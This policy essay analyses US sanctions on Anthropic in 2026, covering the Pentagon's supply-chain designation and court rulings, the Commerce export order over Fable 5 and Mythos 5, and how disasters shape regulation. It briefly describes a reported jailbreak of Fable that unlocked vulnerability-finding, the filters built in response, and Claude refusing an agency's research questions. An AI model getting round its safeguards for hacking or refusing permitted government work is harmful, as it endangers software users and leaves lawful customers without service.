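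Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under both the 2010 and 2018 laws. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to defence contracts.

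The effects spread beyond the military. The Treasury and the housing finance regulator stopped using Claude, one of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model for its Food and Drug Administration work, and more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, weighing the military's needs in wartime against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two decisions left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to sell to other agencies, MeriTalk reported.

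On 27 August Judge Lin decided most of the California case in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She also held that the 2010 law covers covert sabotage, and that openly insisting on contract terms doesn't make a supplier an adversary. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon's came from Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic. Its notices to Congress didn't discuss milder measures. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

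On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority required only a reasonable concern that Claude might fail during an operation, whatever its developer intended. The majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's alleged objection to a planned operation. Judge Lin had read the same incidents differently, noting that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, that Anthropic had helped to fix the problem, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection to the operation.

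Mondaq reports that the majority excused the missing notice as harmless and concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law also required malice.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon by arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon could do, but a weaker reason to call the supplier a security risk, especially when the supplier has offered to help with the move to a competitor, as Amodei repeatedly did.

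On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts and subcontracts, but Judge Lin's permanent injunction blocks the wider measures.

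The Pentagon hasn't softened its position. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk, as reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would be broader restrictions than the two described in the California order.

### Punishment despite cooperation with testers

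The dispute was about what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic hadn't kept government testers out or ignored a bad result. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it for military use, and Anthropic responds to their feedback. The company had also been under a testing agreement with CAISI's predecessor since 2024. The case shows that the government will exclude a leading American developer, even one that cooperates with testers.

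A sanction encourages compliance only if compliance would avert or end it. By setting a deadline, Hegseth implied that agreeing to his terms would avert the designation, and the Pentagon was still negotiating the day after signing it. Michael, who had called Anthropic "hostile" in his risk assessment, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". But the government later argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed. Judge Lin took this as an admission that accepting the terms wouldn't have averted the designation. Other developers may well have learned to avoid public arguments with the Pentagon, but that doesn't help CAISI.

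Developers may also have learned to be less candid. Amodei had told the Pentagon where he thought Claude was unreliable, and the Pentagon then defended the exclusion partly by arguing that Claude might not perform when needed. Since the D.C. Circuit doesn't require bad intent, a department might try to treat an unrepaired weakness found by testers as a supply-chain risk. A court might not accept that argument, but if it did, test results could lead to exclusion, and developers would have another reason to hide faults.

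### How much revenue is at stake

The Pentagon's direct agreement with Anthropic was worth at most about $100 million a year, but exclusion threatened far more revenue because it also put sales to contractors at risk. Anthropic told Judge Lin that the full set of bans would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of the direct agreement.

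The table turns these figures into shares of revenue. The two totals for annual revenue are assumptions, as is the $5 billion loss.

| Revenue lost in a year | Share of $40 billion | Share of $60 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (the direct agreement) | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| $2 billion (the least that "multiple billions" could mean) | 5% | 3.3% |
| $5 billion | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Anthropic had a reason to estimate its losses generously, because it had to prove harm in court. Its estimate also covered the government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with the company, both of which Judge Lin blocked. The remaining exclusion should cost less. According to Mondaq, contractors don't have to remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. But the estimate leaves out damage to the company's reputation.

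Investors seem to have thought Anthropic could bear the loss. The company listed its shares on 19 November, while the exclusion was in force, and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* ("The conflict between the Pentagon and the company that develops Claude"). Reports of its value that week ranged from about $1.3 trillion to almost $2 trillion. Some investors may have expected the courts to lift the exclusion.

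Suppose giving testers full access costs a developer $20 million a model, or $80 million a year for four models. Keeping a government contract that brings in $100 million a year, perhaps half of it profit, wouldn't justify that expense, but avoiding a $2 billion loss would. Acting on the testers' findings can cost more. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue would give up $1 billion if it delayed a launch and lost a tenth of its sales for three months. Only an exclusion that also affected sales to its other customers would be likely to persuade it to delay.

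### Excluding a supplier the government needs

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, but he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use the same product. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites.

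Anthropic's Mythos model, which is especially good at finding weaknesses in software, made exclusion even harder. In April, seven weeks after Trump's ban, White House officials discussed working with the company on the model. According to news reports cited in Judge Lin's order, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was already deploying it. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". Government policy was inconsistent, and in June an export licence order restricted Anthropic's foreign sales.

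The government can exclude a supplier if it does so gradually and a competitor can do the work nearly as well. With five main American developers, this is true of much ordinary work. But the government will be tempted to make an exception for a model that no competitor can match. The threat of exclusion is therefore weakest against the leading developer, whose models testers most need to examine.

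### What a purchasing rule for testing could require

The Pentagon won't use a new Claude model until it has tested and approved the model, so one kind of testing is already a condition of sale. But a bad result only keeps the model out of military systems. FedRAMP checks the security of a cloud service. Neither process requires a developer to let CAISI test a model before its public release.

A purchasing rule could require any developer that sells a model to the government to give CAISI each of its new frontier models 20 business days before release, along with a version without safeguards and access to engineers who can answer questions. CAISI would certify whether the developer had complied, and purchasing officials would check the certificate. Hegseth's January memorandum shows how quickly a department can order a new clause added to its AI contracts, though a rule for the whole government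 would need wider authority.

The rule could also form the middle of an enforcement pyramid. A developer that withheld something would get a written warning and 30 days to comply. After that it would lose new orders, then existing contracts and, as a last resort, its customers among government contractors. Each step would end once the developer complied. Every developer would know the conditions in advance, which Anthropic did not when it accepted its original contract in 2025.

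Such a rule could secure access more easily than it could secure repairs. The government can refuse to buy a model with a serious weakness, but the developer could fix the government's copy and sell the unrepaired version to everyone else. The rule would have more force if developers also had to repair the public version to be eligible. But that condition would give the government something close to a veto over developers that rely on its business, and would invite a challenge over the constitutional limits on official pressure.

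Exceptions would be the most likely way for the rule to fail. A department that urgently wanted a new model would ask for a waiver, and the developer would know that. Waivers would be harder to grant if the department's head had to sign each one and publish the reasons, but much of the government's most urgent demand for AI is for classified work, where officials could keep the reasons secret.

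## Export controls as a sanction

A developer that loses its government contracts can still sell to everyone else, but export controls can block many of those sales. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied such controls to two Anthropic models, and for two weeks no customer, American or foreign, could use either one.

### How an export rule can stop a product at home

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under the Export Administration Regulations. A company may need a licence to send a controlled item out of the United States, to move it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it within a foreign country.

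Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that when a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, it also counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the term covers a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa. It also covers companies incorporated abroad.

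The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually sets licence requirements in published rules. It can also send an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that a named export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, and BIS doesn't have to publish it or seek public comment first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before issuing a broader public rule.

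A company that receives a letter can apply for a licence but must stop the export while it waits. If it can't tell its foreign customers from its American ones, it has to stop serving both.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable was open to the public and had safeguards against uses such as finding security holes in software. Mythos had some of those safeguards removed and was available to a limited group.

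Officials then learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), an Amazon researcher had found it, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information on. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

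At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on the company needed a licence to export either model to any country or release it to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) adds that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

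Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, though the company had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. As Anthropic understood it, the technique consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, and nobody had found a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic doubted that any developer could yet block every narrow jailbreak, so it thought that applying the same standard across the industry would halt almost all new releases.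 It still supported a government power to block unsafe models, provided that Congress created a fair and transparent process for using it.

On 14 June a senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The next day Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions (Cyber Security News, 2026, *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*).

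On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had adequate safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos. The company no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. He lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

| Dates | What the order allowed without a licence | What customers could use |
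|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | No order in force | Fable for the public, Mythos for a limited group |
| 12 to 26 June | Both models for US citizens, permanent residents and American companies, if no foreign person had access | Neither model |
| 26 to 30 June | The same, plus Mythos for listed organisations and their foreign staff | Mythos for the listed organisations |
| From 1 July | No order in force | Both models again |

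In his letter of 30 June, seen by Reuters, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, tell the government about malicious activity, and "work diligently" with it on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models" (Hindustan Times, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*). According to DW, he added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

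CyberScoop reports that Anthropic also trained new filters for Fable to block the techniques in Amazon's report, and that CAISI stress-tested the filters. Anthropic said they would block those techniques 99.9 per cent of the time. It also expected them to flag harmless coding requests more often, which makes Fable less useful to people who defend software.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While the order was in force, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed. In its 26 June announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had shown the government what the models could do and given it the partners' names. It called the arrangement a "short-term step" and the best route to a wider release within weeks. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the announcement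 without naming the company. A version of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on general sale in July.

OpenAI also objected to the process it had agreed to. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes the company as saying it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing wasn't a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

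No source reports that officials threatened OpenAI with an export order. They had little need to, because the company had already seen its main competitor lose its two newest models on a Friday evening. HSF Kramer concludes that the possibility of last-minute export controls makes it risky to opt out of a formally voluntary review.

### The order as a step in an enforcement pyramid

Ten days before the letter, President Trump's executive order had disclaimed mandatory licensing of new models but left export powers untouched. For Anthropic, the result was still close to mandatory licensing. Lutnick wrote on 30 June that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

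The two sides disagree about how the government came to use export controls. If Sacks is right, officials tried persuasion and escalated after a refusal, roughly as Ayres and Braithwaite advise. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. On either account, Commerce skipped most of the middle steps of the enforcement pyramid. It could have sent its evidence with a written warning and a few days to respond. It could also have required a licence only for users in the countries that worried it most, or let the trusted partners keep using Mythos from the start, instead of allowing it two weeks later.

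The best defence of the government is that Fable was already on sale. If a jailbreak gave the public Mythos's hacking abilities, each day spent on warnings was another day someone could use them. Anthropic replied that other models could find the same flaws, which addresses the demonstration it had seen but not what else the technique might have unlocked. Neither side published enough for outsiders to judge. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, reports that at least one security researcher who saw the work thought it was ordinary defensive research, not a jailbreak. He also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

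Hoefer describes two grounds for controlling a model. A government could restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available models don't. Controls would then be rare, but officials would need thorough and current knowledge of every rival model, including Chinese ones. Or the government could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is on the market. This rule is easier to administer and lets the government act before a dangerous ability spreads, but nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive. Anthropic bases its objections on the first, narrower ground. Lutnick did not choose between the two in his letter, and no published standard links a given test result to a given restriction.

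Without such a standard, developers can't predict what will trigger the next step. In this case, the trigger was a finding by Amazon, which its chief executive reported to officials. Amazon's stake in Anthropic makes a malicious report unlikely, but a developer's rivals could make similar reports in bad faith. Officials need a way to check tips before they shut anything down.

Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right. Some observers therefore saw the order as part of a campaign against Anthropic. If other developers see it that way, they will conclude that they should stay on good terms with the administration, and doing so may have little to do with how they treat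 testers.

Commerce de-escalated better than it escalated. It relaxed the order in two stages as Anthropic cooperated, while keeping the threat of reimposing it. But Anthropic's undertakings are vague. Nobody outside the department can tell when a company has stopped working "diligently", so Commerce can decide almost freely whether Anthropic has kept its word. Anthropic faces this uncertainty each time it releases a model.

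The case also shows that governments, unlike Ayres and Braithwaite's broadcasting authority, will sometimes use an extreme sanction. An export order is easier to use than a station closure because officials can narrow or withdraw it by letter within days. A long order would be harder to sustain. Cyber Security News reports that the European Commission warned against discriminatory controls, and Rozenshtein thought a prolonged ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry.

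### Whether the threat produced cooperation

All five main American developers had agreed to testing before the 12 June order, so the order can't be why they let testers in. Anthropic had also shown the government its model before release, but this didn't protect it.

The order's effect on repairs is much clearer. Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model when officials asked. Within 18 days of losing its sales, Anthropic had built new filters and accepted a duty to work with the government on later releases. It had already promised to monitor for jailbreaks and shut them down, so it might have built filters anyway, but probably not so fast or in a form that blocked so much harmless use. This is the strongest case so far of a government sanction making a frontier developer act on a finding about a model.

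OpenAI's motives are more mixed. It had worked with CAISI since 2024 and later gave both governments' testers early access to other models. It may also have worried about misuse of GPT-5.6. A developer can restrict a model without being threatened with export controls, as Anthropic did in April when it limited an earlier version of Mythos to selected partners. But OpenAI clearly disliked letting the government choose its customers, and the timing suggests that it wanted to avoid an order of its own.

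An example with invented figures shows why the threat of a shutdown works better for getting weaknesses repaired than for getting testers access. Suppose a new model brings in $20 million a day, so an 18-day shutdown costs $360 million, and giving testers full access costs $20 million. Giving access pays only if it lowers the chance of a shutdown by more than about 5.6 percentage points, and after what happened to Anthropic, a developer might well doubt that it does. Now suppose officials have already complained about a weakness that would cost $50 million to fix. If ignoring them brings a 50 per cent chance of the shutdown, the expected loss is $180 million, so the developer will make the repair.

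The same threat gives a developer a reason to hide weaknesses, for example by offering outside researchers less access or making partners sign stricter confidentiality agreements.

### Arguments about the legal basis

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One is a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation, section 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

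Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign military-intelligence use had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But the regulation concerns listed countries, while the order covered every foreign person, a scope the firm calls unprecedented. A Canadian lawyer asking Fable to summarise a contract needed a licence, as did a Russian intelligence officer. A narrower order would have matched the regulation better and might have let most customers keep their access, because blocking a few countries and screening suspicious accounts is easier than checking everyone's citizenship.

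Using a model over the internet may not be an export. The user types a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website. Harvard Law Review's essay adds that a 2016 rule excluded merely potential access to technology, and calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer from Fable as a release of Fable's technology.

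The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this. The essay's answer is that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat with a model controlled technology.

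Rozenshtein is more favourable to the government and finds the legal framework at least plausible. He separates three things that Commerce might control:

- **The weights.** They fit the law best, but a control on them would hardly affect customers, who never receive them. It would mostly shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including those needed to fix the problem.
- **Dangerous answers.** The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify if they were needed to use controlled hacking equipment or software.
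- **All use of the model.** Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, so only a complete ban on foreign access would work.

The last argument depends on how well the filters worked, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter also didn't identify any controlled item that the models' answers would help someone develop or use. Commerce therefore has a stronger case for controlling a specific kind of dangerous output than for the blanket order it issued.

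Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bill had not become law by mid-November. Its supporters evidently thought BIS needed the extra power, which counts against the claim that BIS already had it.

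### Court review and the November rule

No court has ruled on whether the controls were lawful. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked the court to suspend the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export statute, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. The controls ended a week later, and Legion then dropped its case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

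A dispute over one of these orders can end before a judge rules on it. In the supply-chain dispute, Anthropic got its first court order against the government 17 days after filing suit, and the whole export dispute lasted only slightly longer. The 2018 Act also exempts export decisions from most of the usual statute on judicial review, so a challenger would probably have to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A company losing sales every day will usually prefer to settle, and the government can then use the same disputed power again.

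In November BIS claimed more authority over remote access to chips. Its new rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, even if the data centre is outside those countries. BIS had earlier advised that its rules didn't cover selling computing capacity. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for every part of the change.

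The rule took effect on 19 November. It also removed the one listed control on model weights, a Biden administration measure that the Trump administration had never enforced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Commerce has become bolder about remote access in general but no longer has a standing rule for models, so the next restriction on a model would probably have to come by private letter again. Mayer Brown had suggested in June that BIS could instead publish the technical features that concern it in a temporary category for emerging technologies, so that every developer would know in advance whether its model was likely to need a licence.

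### Models that export controls hardly reach

Export rules generally exempt software and technology that anyone can obtain freely. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the exemption probably applies, and Commerce could not recall the copies by letter anyway. Commerce might still order a developer to get a licence before publishing, but only if it knew about the model beforehand. A developer that publishes its weights without telling anyone beforehand is therefore safer from this sanction than one that keeps its model on its own servers and invites testers in. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. This objection is good for published weights but weaker for Fable, because Anthropic could switch it off within hours.

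A developer can also reduce the sanction's effect by serving only Americans. The order of 12 June let US citizens and permanent residents keep using both models, and Anthropic shut them down worldwide only because it could not identify those users. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect users' citizenship. If it could check everyone, and 40 per cent of its sales were foreign, the shutdown in the earlier example would cost it $144 million instead of $360 million. An American criminal with a working jailbreak could still use the model.

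## How disasters lead to regulation

If a frontier model caused a disaster that export controls had failed to prevent, Congress might require a licence for every new model or ban some models outright. Nobody has passed such a law, but the prospect of it may be the strongest sanction behind an access-only regime. The argument has four premises:

1. A disaster involving a frontier model would lead to severe legislation.
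2. Developers foresee this.
3. The prospect changes what they do now.
4. Cooperating with government testers lowers the risk.

### How attention turns into law

In the 1980s the political scientist John Kingdon described policy-making as three largely separate streams: problems that people have noticed, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A law becomes likely when the three come together, usually briefly. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* explains that a sudden, rare and harmful event, known as a focusing event, can open this "window of opportunity" by revealing a policy failure and mobilising people to correct it.

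Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed the main issues on the agenda. Interest groups then often tried to expand the issue or contain it. After an AI disaster, campaigners would probably argue that any frontier model could have done the same, while developers would blame one company or one criminal.

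Legislators in a hurry tend to use existing drafts. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation, according to the publisher's summary of Birkland's *After Disaster*. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident led to less change, because its effects were hard to see and nuclear politics was already polarised. A cyberattack that blacked out a city would be as visible as an oil spill, but if investigators couldn't establish how much an AI model had helped the attackers, the political response might be more like the one after Three Mile Island.

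Congress already has AI bills to choose from, including one that would make release depend on a review by the National Security Agency. Developers can read these bills, so they have some idea of what rules would follow a disaster. They also have a reason to get a milder bill written beforehand.

### Four disasters and their laws

| Disaster | Proposals already under discussion | Main law that followed | What it did |
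|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | A food and drug bill, introduced in 1933 | June 1938 | Made companies show that a new drug was safe before selling it |
| Thalidomide, around 1960 | A drug bill, introduced in 1961 | October 1962 | Added proof that a drug works and closed a loophole in approvals |
| Bhopal, December 1984 | Renewal of a programme for cleaning up toxic waste | October 1986 | Made factories disclose their chemicals and emissions |
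| Deepwater Horizon, April 2010 | Mostly plans for collecting more oil revenue | July 2012 | Directed most of the civil fines to the Gulf coast |

The 1938 law is the best evidence that a disaster can lead to a regulator gaining a veto. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, a history by Cavers, who helped draft the bill, describes five years of committee work that the public hardly noticed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) couldn't legally spend money on lobbying Congress, so its staff exhibited harmful products that the existing law allowed. A reporter called the collection the "American Chamber of Horrors". A body that tests AI models could build support for a law in the same way, provided it was free to publish its findings.

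In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of a new antibacterial drug without testing it for toxicity. The solvent was a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had broken only a labelling rule, by calling the drug an "elixir" when it contained no alcohol. It paid a fine of $26,000, according to EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths*. The FDA's *Part II*, from its official history, credits the public outcry with reshaping the drug rules in the bill that became the 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and pushing it through Congress.

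Cavers thought there had seldom been reason to doubt that some law would pass. The deaths therefore probably mattered most for the law's timing and content. He also wrote that a more ambitious licensing scheme had never been politically feasible, yet the final act gave the FDA power to keep an unsafe new drug off the market. Carpenter and Sin (2007) warn against reading too much into such stories in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, noting that scholars routinely attribute new regulatory statutes to tragedies but have rarely tested the claim.

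Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA didn't object within a set time, normally 60 days. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data. Elsewhere the drug caused thousands of severe birth defects. When the story reached American newspapers in July 1962, Congress was considering a drug bill from Senator Estes Kefauver that had grown out of hearings on high prices. The bill passed three months later without his main proposals on patents, but it required companies to prove that their drugs were effective. It also ended automatic approval, the same loophole that the American AI Security Act would create for AI models.

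The leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, but the US Congress acted only after another leak, at the company's plant in West Virginia in 1985. It attached new rules to the bill renewing the clean-up programme. These required factories to plan for emergencies with local officials and publish their toxic emissions each year, but set no limit on those emissions. King and Lenox later used the emissions figures to study Responsible Care. The prospect of a similar disclosure law for AI would be unlikely to make a company delay a launch.

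### The oil spill that changed few statutes

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan measured how long people paid attention. The New York Times and the Washington Post ran 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March 2010 and more than 200 in May, but by August the number was approaching its usual level.

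Public opinion shifted after the Deepwater Horizon spill but moved back within a year. In a March 2010 Gallup poll, Americans put developing energy ahead of protecting the environment by seven percentage points. A month into the spill, protecting the environment led by 16 points. By March 2011, energy was ahead again, by nine. Congressional hearings on offshore regulation also rose and then fell, from one in the 14 years before the spill to 13 in 2010 and three in 2012.

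After the Deepwater Horizon spill, members of Congress introduced more than 150 proposals on oil spills before their term ended in January 2011. Three became law, mostly dealing with short-term matters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enacted and Proposed Oil Spill Legislation in the 112th Congress*. The House passed a broader bill, but the Senate never voted on it. A Senate committee approved removing the $75 million cap on an oil company's liability for economic damage, according to Legal Planet's *Legislative response to the Deepwater Horizon disaster* (2010). Opponents said this would ruin smaller operators, and Congress kept the cap. In April 2012, members of the presidential commission on the spill gave Congress a D for its response, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says* (2012).

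The Interior Department did much more, because companies already needed its permits to drill. Within six weeks of the explosion, it stopped new deep-water drilling. A court blocked the order, and the department replaced it with another that had much the same effect. It did not issue the first new deep-water permit until the end of February 2011. The department also required companies to get independent checks of their blowout equipment and made a voluntary industry safety standard binding. Harvard EELP's *Deepwater Horizon Ten Years Later* (2020) describes further rules up to 2016 and the Trump administration's later efforts to weaken them.

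The most dramatic reform was to split the offshore regulator into three agencies. Carrigan found that the split hardly changed how its staff worked together. In his view, it satisfied the demand for action without committing the government to policies that the public would soon stop wanting. Harvard EELP, by contrast, sees the split as a lasting protection against conflicts of interest.

If Congress were equally slow after an AI disaster, CAISI couldn't step in as the Interior Department did. Another department might stretch its existing powers, as Commerce did with its June export order. Developers may have more reason to fear such a move than a new statute.

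### How often disasters change the rules

*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects ten case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses it describes range from stricter standards to "cosmetically masking inaction". *Recalibrating risk*, the book's conclusion, lists hurricanes Katrina and Sandy and American mass shootings as events that may have produced no significant regulatory change. It also mentions a programme against acid rain that Congress created without a crisis.

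The book mostly covers cases in which some change followed, so a developer can't use it to estimate how often a disaster leads to a law. The cases discussed here suggest that Congress acts fastest when it has a nearly finished bill and the disaster exposes an obvious gap in existing law. A testing bill in committee is closer to finished than anything Congress had on drilling safety in early 2010, but much less developed than a bill that has been revised for five years.

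### Whether developers foresee the law and act on it

Drug and food companies in the 1930s expected regulation, so they lobbied to keep the law narrow and tried to convince the public that it was adequate. Cavers believed they held back from defeating the bill because they might lose their customers' trust and would only face another campaign. Even with a law expected, the elixir's maker sold a drug it hadn't tested.

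The oil industry had even more warning, since Congress had passed a major law after the Exxon Valdez spill. But between 1975 and 2009, drilling in federal waters spilled only about 121,000 barrels. Less than three weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, President Obama said that rigs "generally don't cause spills". Four of the largest companies set up a joint venture to build equipment for containing deep-water blowouts only after the disaster, when they needed the equipment to get permits again.

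Nuclear utilities acted together to prevent another accident, but they had just lived through one, and their regulator could close a plant. Frontier developers have had no comparable accident. They discuss catastrophic risks more openly than oil companies did before 2010, so they are more likely to foresee a harsh law after a disaster. But a developer that foresees the law can still expect a competitor's model to cause the disaster.

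### Whether cooperation with testers lowers the risk

Testers can prevent a disaster only if they find the relevant weakness and the developer repairs it. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards shows that this can happen, but testing Fable before its release didn't prevent the jailbreak behind the June order. A disaster might also involve a model that no government tested, such as one with published weights or one from China. Thalidomide and Bhopal did their worst damage outside the United States but still led to new rules for American companies.

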